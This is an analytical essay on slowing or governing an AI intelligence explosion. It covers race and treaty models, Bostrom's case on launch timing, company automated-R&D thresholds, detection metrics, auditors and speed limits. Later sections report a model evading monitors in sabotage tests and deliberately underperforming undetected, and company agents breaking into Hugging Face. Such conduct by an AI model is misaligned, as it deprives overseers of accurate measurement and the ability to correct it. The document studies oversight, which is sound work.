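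Companies can keep racing even when they would all prefer a slower race. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies that compete for a commercial prize. A company that speeds up improves its own chance of winning, but all three share the extra danger. When they race, they complete the scenario in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that set the pace best for the three jointly, they would take 69 months and the chance would be about 4%. If only one company slows to that pace, the others slow only part of the way. Gan built the 18 months and the 75% into the model, so the useful result is how much a common rule changes them.

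A rule could limit the danger itself, and the AI Futures Project has suggested a cap of 1% existential risk per company per month. Gan finds that a government can guarantee both a cap close to this and a delay of at most a year only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes. At 69%, a company could meet both limits by spending a year entirely on safety and then developing at the original speed, with all its spare computing power going to safety. Customers would get no service until the end of the scenario, and would lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. An 8% chance of catastrophe would remain. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is.

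Countries face the same problem as companies. In Gan's model of international agreements, the leading country is six months ahead, but its rival would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped, because the rival makes most of its progress by copying and would have less and less left to copy. If the leader alone pauses for a year, the chance of a global catastrophe falls from 80% to 29%. If it paused for longer, it would lose its lead. If both countries pause for two years, the chance falls to 7%.

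That last figure assumes that the first country to finish can end the danger from both countries' AI. If the other country's AI stays dangerous until that country finishes too, the chance is still 79% after a two-year joint pause. The benefit therefore depends heavily on what the winner could do to protect everyone else.

An agreement also becomes harder to keep as chips accumulate. The time a cheating rival needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two, so the other country has less time to notice and respond and needs more monitoring. In Gan's example, the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months. If the rival has as much computing power as the leader, no agreement works at the original monitoring cost.

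Gan chose the countries' payoffs for illustration, so the exact dates deserve little weight. But the problem is serious for Plan A, whose pause would last five years. Cheaper inspections or limits on new chips would help. Some readers of Plan A want to go further and dismantle the factories that make advanced chips. Doing so would give inspectors more time, but a secret project with 100,000 chips might then be a much greater threat, because nobody else would be making much progress.

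### Bostrom's case for accepting risk

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease, since everyone alive today will die without much better medicine. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. In his paper, he asks what timing would be best for existing people, leaving out future generations and what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as whether people live in a simulation.

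The simplest version compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years, because roughly 0.07% of healthy people that age die each year. With x as the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy if

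(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%. The result depends on the enormous gain in lifespan. If people could expect only 60 years after a successful launch, x would have to be below 33%. If those years were also twice as good, the limit would be 67%.

Bostrom then assumes that safety research reduces the risk over time. Suppose a launch today has a 20% chance of killing everyone, each year of research cuts that chance by a fifth, and someone alive today has a 2.5% chance of dying each year before the launch. That person has an 80% chance of surviving an immediate launch. If developers wait a year, the chance of living to see the launch and surviving it is 0.975 × 0.84, or 82%. This chance peaks at about 83% after three years, then falls because the added risk of dying before the launch exceeds the gain in safety. If the initial risk is only 5%, an immediate launch is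 best.

In most of Bostrom's cases, the best delay is a few years at most. Very fast safety progress favours an early launch because most of the safety benefit arrives soon. Very slow progress also favours an early launch, because waiting achieves little. The best delay is longest when progress is between these extremes. If the risk is extremely high and research hardly reduces it, the best choice in the model is never to launch.

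Other values change the timing. If people care less about benefits in the distant future, the long lives after a launch count for less, which usually favours waiting. A better quality of life afterwards favours launching earlier, but only up to a point, since people must survive the launch to enjoy it. Giving priority to people who are worse off also shortens the delay. Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

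### Whether to count only existing people

The best delay is much longer if the aim is to protect humanity's future. Ordinary deaths don't end humanity, so the only downside of waiting a year is the chance that something else destroys it in that time. If that chance is 0.1% a year, the best delay in the example above rises from three years to 17, and the risk at launch falls from about 10% to under 0.5%.

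Damon Binder made an earlier calculation of this kind in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. He was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish people who want to survive should accept larger risks, so better safety methods could sometimes encourage them to launch AGI when humanity would do better to wait.

The online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* begins by explaining that Bostrom set aside humanity's long-term survival, and that anyone who wants to know the best timing overall must consider other factors too. One critic in the discussion of the paper expects people to quote it in favour of acceleration anyway. The reply is that concern for existing people may be one part of a more plausible view, and so is worth studying separately. Defenders add that governments rarely give much weight to people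 who might live thousands of years from now.

Average life expectancy is a poor guide even for existing people. A 3% chance of living 1,400 years works out to 42 years on average, but few people with 40 years left would accept a 97% chance of dying today to get it. Bostrom answers that he never meant the 97% figure as an acceptable risk, and his later models allow for the possibility that extra years matter less to someone who already has many.

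In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the position in Bostrom's paper accelerationist and finds it abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI could kill him before he reaches 65. People alive today can therefore disagree with Bostrom out of self-interest, especially if they think the risk is high and research could reduce it quickly.

Bostrom's argument shows that a small remaining risk doesn't justify endless delay if superintelligence is the only way to save billions of people. It gives much weaker support for launching soon, because the right time to launch depends on the initial risk and the rate of safety progress, and nobody knows either.

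### Where researchers and governments stand

In August and September 2025, interviewers asked 25 leading researchers about AI that automates AI research. The researchers worked at companies such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and at universities such as Berkeley, Princeton and Stanford. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The participants agreed that AI agents would gradually change from assistants into autonomous developers, but disagreed about what would happen next. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at leading companies.

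They were also split on whether governments should set "red lines" that AI developers must not cross. Almost all favoured measures that would make companies more transparent. Transparency matters because 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the systems best at coding and research for themselves, out of public view. The sample is small, and the interviews took place before the acceleration and the security incidents of 2026, which may have changed some minds.

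The US government has so far chosen to go ahead, with voluntary checks. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, attributes American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to burden companies with too much regulation. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the order encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release, down from 90 days in earlier drafts.

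On 29 September, five AI developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI) and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and no limit on speed, so in the model each company still gains as much from racing as before. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make it binding.

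The European Union's Code of Practice regulates how developers manage the risk of losing control of AI, but doesn't prohibit superintelligence. Amodei notes that the White House has moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. This is the most concrete step so far between the United States and China, though it is much smaller than anything in Plan A. A hotline could help the two governments avoid mistaking an accident for an attack, but it wouldn't let either check what the other is building.

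## Setting thresholds and telling when one has been crossed

To slow an intelligence explosion, or hold a company to a promise to stop, people need some way to tell that the explosion has begun. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each described a level of automated AI research that calls for new safeguards or a halt. Their thresholds differ a good deal, and each company mostly decides for itself whether it has reached its own.

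### What the companies have promised

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) was still the foundation of its approach. Google DeepMind's threshold comes from its 2025 framework, as summarised in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026).

| Threshold | When it applies | Promised or recommended response |
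|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated R&D | Models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at a competitive cost, or automation plausibly helps to double the pace of AI progress | Ambitious security projects, logs of all critical development work, alignment tests and published risk reports |
| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as giving every researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" would have in 2024 | Stronger security |
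| OpenAI, Critical | The model is "a superhuman research-scientist agent", or a new generation takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | "Halt further development" until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, machine learning R&D | The model could significantly accelerate AI development | High security |

Anthropic's doubling threshold is more demanding than it sounds. In the policy's example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one, an 81-fold gain. If compute still only tripled, algorithmic efficiency would have to improve 27-fold in that year, which would normally take three years.

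Anthropic wouldn't necessarily stop at its threshold. It promises to delay development if it has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to delay if all its competitors at this level can make such a case and Anthropic can't match their safety. Otherwise it may pause but doesn't have to. It argues that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace.

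OpenAI's promise to halt is firmer, but its test of pace could come too late. Suppose that compute and software each account for half of progress, as in Anthropic's example, and that compute keeps growing at its old rate. Software then has to improve three times as fast as before for overall progress to double its pace, and nine times as fast for overall progress to reach five times its old pace. In the timetable for a software explosion described earlier, software reaches those speeds after about 13 and 17 months. OpenAI would then wait several months to confirm the result, but the timetable's curve reaches infinity after 19 months. Real progress would stop following the curve before then, but a fast explosion could still be far advanced by the time the test confirmed it.

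Both companies also have a test that should apply sooner. Anthropic's is whether its models could replace its researchers, and OpenAI's is whether it has a superhuman AI research scientist. The timetable assumes that AI already does all the research, in which case Anthropic's test would be met and OpenAI's might be. Whether these tests apply sooner in practice therefore depends largely on how readily each company admits that its AI has reached this level.

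### What they have concluded so far

In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force. It added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work, although the policy didn't yet require one.

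Newer evidence comes closer to the threshold. METR estimated that the pace of Anthropic's progress had almost doubled, mostly because of AI. Anthropic could still reasonably argue that it hasn't crossed the threshold, because its policy compares the present pace with the fastest earlier pace over at least three generations of models, while METR used an average. The policy also requires signs that progress will accelerate further.

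OpenAI has already reached a Critical level for hacking, though not for self-improvement. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, outside experts disputed whether it had crossed that threshold. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models…* (2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the break-in didn't count, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Another view in the article was that crossing it might require a model to find a more severe flaw, such as one that gave an attacker deep control of an operating system.

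OpenAI later announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model qualifies as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack given only a high-level goal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) confirmed that Astra met the threshold.

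OpenAI encrypted saved versions of the model, monitored all its tool use, and required it to pass alignment tests before wider use inside the company. It paused work that didn't comply, then released Astra on 3 September. The framework permits the release because the halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified safeguards it considers adequate. But the system card reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, and that it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors when researchers asked it to attempt sabotage.

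OpenAI did set one good precedent with the announcement by acting when it could no longer rule out the capability, without waiting for proof. The same standard would be sensible for automated research, where proof may come after research has accelerated. Astra's failures at some debugging tasks suggest it isn't a superhuman research scientist yet.

### Signs that an explosion has begun

The most obvious sign is the share of research that AI does. Anthropic's figure of 26% counts work that AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises and approves the result. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that this definition doesn't require the person to understand the work. Companies can also survey their staff or use software to track how researchers spend their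 time. Surveys can miss automation, because people may stop counting a task as part of their job once AI does it.

Automating a high share of research tasks doesn't guarantee fast progress, because the few tasks left to people can slow down the rest. Automating those last tasks would hardly change the share but could greatly speed up the research. The number of human researchers can also mislead. It may rise until shortly before full automation, because the work that only people can do becomes more valuable.

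Algorithmic progress, measured by how much less compute a new model needs to reach an old score, is closer to what matters. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. But old results can become much easier to reach while the best achievable result stays the same. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* gives the example of a test on which models need less and less compute to score 50%, but none scores above 75%.

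Extra compute can also look like algorithmic progress. The same paper cites a comparison of the transformer with the LSTM, an older network design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a small training run and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times as large. A company that only bought more chips would therefore seem to have improved its algorithms.

Spending may reveal automation that a company doesn't announce. The usual measure is compute's share of all research spending. Suppose a company spends $6 billion on compute, $3 billion on staff and $1 billion on everything else, so compute's share is 60%. If it replaces half of its staff with AI and spends the savings on compute, the share rises to 75%. But the share also rises, to 69%, if the price of compute goes up by half and nothing else changes.

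If a company's own AI agents use a growing amount of compute relative to its customers, automation is a more likely explanation than ordinary growth. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI researchers. Chan and colleagues add that outsiders need these figures to estimate r, the returns to research effort. Companies have a strong reason to keep the figures secret, because competitors could use them to learn what a company is working on.

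Generation times show how quickly one improvement can contribute to the next, but only if everyone agrees on what a generation is. According to a LessWrong commentary on Astra's system card, version 6.1 already existed and could largely be trained within a week. That would be a very short generation, but a week of extra training may add far less than a new model built from scratch. A company that releases models twice as often, each with half the usual gain, isn't progressing any faster. Reports of generation times should therefore include the size of each improvement.

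No single sign is enough to show that a threshold has been crossed, and most signs appear only after an acceleration has started. They are more convincing together. If AI does a growing share of the research, efficiency doubles in less and less time on a fixed stock of chips, and the company gives more compute to its own agents, the pattern is hard to explain without a feedback loop.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes 14 metrics, several of which track human control instead of speed. Companies would record which actions AI may take without approval, how often it tries to subvert the research, and how many faults in its work people discover only later. It would be particularly worrying if AI took a larger part in major decisions while its work became more faulty.

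### How thresholds fail

Tests can no longer measure improvement once a model reaches the top score, as Claude Opus 4.6 had done on all of Anthropic's hacking evaluations by February 2026. Anthropic had already stopped specifying its threshold tests in advance in 2024, because the most accurate tests changed too often. Instead, it began to require an argument that a model was far enough from the threshold. This is more flexible, but it relies more on the judgement of the company's own employees.

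Those people have an interest in the answer. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision on its risk assessments, and OpenAI's leaders can reject the advice of its internal safety group. Anthropic requires outside review if it has published a heavily redacted report on a model that crosses the research threshold. This requirement applies only after Anthropic itself concludes that the model has crossed the threshold, although the trust that helps govern the company can request a review at any time.

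*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 named outside evaluators for biology and hacking but none for self-improvement. The article argues that independent bodies should decide when a model crosses the line. This would remove the company's financial interest from the decision, though the decision would still be hard.

Companies also use their most capable models internally before outsiders see them. Bodkin and colleagues note that unreleased models caused recent security incidents, so rules that apply only at release would have come too late. Anthropic's policy does cover internal models. The company promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that one poses significantly greater risks than earlier models. Thirty days may be quick enough today but would be too slow during an intelligence explosion.

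Finally, companies rewrite thresholds as their models approach them. Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025, with one threshold for fully automating entry-level research and another for dramatically accelerating progress. In February 2026, two weeks after admitting that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had crossed its threshold, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The current version has no separate entry-level threshold, though Anthropic suggests in it that earlier thresholds may be sensible. Anthropic clarified the remaining threshold in April and revised it again in July.

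Suppose AI makes research far more productive, but ideas become harder to find at the same rate, so overall progress stays steady. In its July revision, Anthropic clarified that this wouldn't meet its test of acceleration. That makes sense for detecting an explosion, but less sense for protecting human control, because the company could come to depend on AI for most of its research without triggering the test.

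Revising a threshold isn't evidence of bad faith, and a corrected threshold is better than a badly worded one. Some of the difficulty in wording thresholds may be unavoidable. Bodkin and colleagues quote a researcher, interviewed in 2025 about automated AI research, who warned that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger itself. But a company that changes its wording after testing a model should also publish the result under the old wording. A threshold doesn't constrain a company much if the company won't do this, or if it can't describe an observation that would count as crossing the threshold.

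### What the law requires

Neither company's threshold comes from the law. Anthropic calls its policy voluntary, and OpenAI says that its framework includes practices beyond the legal requirements.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires large developers to describe their approach to "assessing and managing catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use" of their models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act of 2025 also requires safety plans from large developers, and the European Union's code of practice covers loss of control.

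Chan and colleagues cite all three and conclude that current rules either cover internal AI research inadequately or don't specify which indicators companies must report. A description of a company's approach to risk is much less informative than a measurement. For example, a regulator could read a company's plan for overseeing AI systems that do research without learning how much of the research those systems do, or whether each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last.

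### Reporting, auditors and speed limits

Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to file standard reports. These would cover how much research AI does, how fast algorithms improve, what limits progress and how companies divide their spending. Companies would also disclose how AI contributes to major research decisions, how people oversee it, and any incidents involving internal systems. The strictest rules would apply to companies whose AI is among the best at AI research or is above some level of skill at it.

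Reports can be wrong or incomplete, so Chan and colleagues also suggest placing independent auditors inside some companies. They compare this with the American agencies that supervise nuclear power plants and banks. Auditors could see a model before the company used it internally and check whether people really review the work they approve. The auditors would need unredacted evidence, which outsiders don't get from Anthropic's published reports.

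Bodkin and colleagues propose that auditors test people as well as machines. In a "comprehension audit", an auditor chooses a piece of research and asks the team responsible to explain it without help from AI. The team must understand the design and code in depth, but doesn't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry can fully do that. If the team fails, work on that piece would stop until the team can explain it. Repeated failures would suspend the team's right to release anything.

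This attaches a definite consequence to a loss of understanding. Bodkin and colleagues report that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed a level of automation in its published metrics that would trigger limits. They also found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code with fewer human review comments per line. Comprehension audits would be most useful alongside tests of the AI itself, because people can understand a design and still miss a fault hidden in it, and auditors could examine only a small sample of what a million AI researchers produce.

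Chan and colleagues' most direct proposal is to limit how much capabilities may increase in a given period, which their summary calls a speed limit. This would give people time to study each system before the next one arrived. Regulators would have to choose a measure carefully, because steady progress on one scale can be exponential on another, as with Ord's chess ratings. A company could also stay under the limit by saving up better algorithms and using them all at once in the next period, unless auditors could see its unreleased work.

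They also suggest giving regulators a way to pause particular research jobs in data centres, and requiring some automated research to run on isolated networks. But they warn that a badly designed system could let a government slow every company except the one it favours. That company could then gain the kind of decisive lead the power to pause research was meant to prevent. Favouritism would be harder if the regulator published the formula, applied it to every company above the same level and allowed appeals to an independent court. Confidential reporting protects trade secrets, but if the regulator also keeps its calculations secret, outsiders can't tell whether it is being fair.

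### A threshold for the hypothetical company

The company with a million AI researchers would meet Anthropic's substitution test at once if the copies were cheap enough to run. OpenAI's wording is less clear, because these researchers match the best people but don't surpass them. If they don't count as superhuman, the halt might not apply until after several months of fivefold progress.

It would do better to adopt a rule before the copies train their first successor. For example, it could stop training successors if any of the following happened:

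1. Software efficiency, measured on a fixed stock of chips, doubled in less than three months.
2. Two doublings in a row each took less time than the one before.
3. The company's reviewers and monitors caught fewer than 95 of 100 faults that outside auditors had secretly planted in the copies' work.

During the stop, the copies could continue safety research on an isolated network. Training would resume only when the auditors agreed that people could oversee the next system. The numbers are examples, but the company would have to set them in advance.

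In the timetable above, the speed rule would apply after about nine months and the acceleration rule after ten and a half, both well before OpenAI's test of pace. The speed rule would also apply to a short burst that fades, as in the earlier example where the first doubling takes one month and each later one takes longer. That would be a false alarm about an explosion but still a good reason to stop, since software would be changing faster than people could examine it.

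The rule avoids some of the usual failures. Auditors would make the measurements themselves and set new, secret tasks as the old ones became too easy for models. The rule would apply before a successor existed, so the company couldn't escape it by keeping a model private. Any change to its wording would apply only after the next successor, and the auditors would publish the results under both versions. A fee on all developers could fund the auditors, so that no company could threaten to stop paying.

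Other weaknesses would remain. A review system that caught only 90% of faults overall would catch at least 95 out of 100 planted faults about 6% of the time, so the auditors would have to repeat the test. The test also shows only whether reviewers can catch sabotage, not whether the AI would attempt it. The rule doesn't limit how capable the AI eventually becomes either, since a company that doubled its software's efficiency exactly every three months would improve it 16-fold in a year.

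The AI could also hide its progress. In tests designed to make it evade monitoring, Astra could underperform on purpose without being detected. A successor that did this would make the software look less efficient than it was, so the first two rules might never apply. OpenAI's framework suggests using a cautious upper estimate of a model's ability when this could happen. The auditors could do the same, but they would again be relying on judgement, and the company would have strong reason to dispute their estimate.
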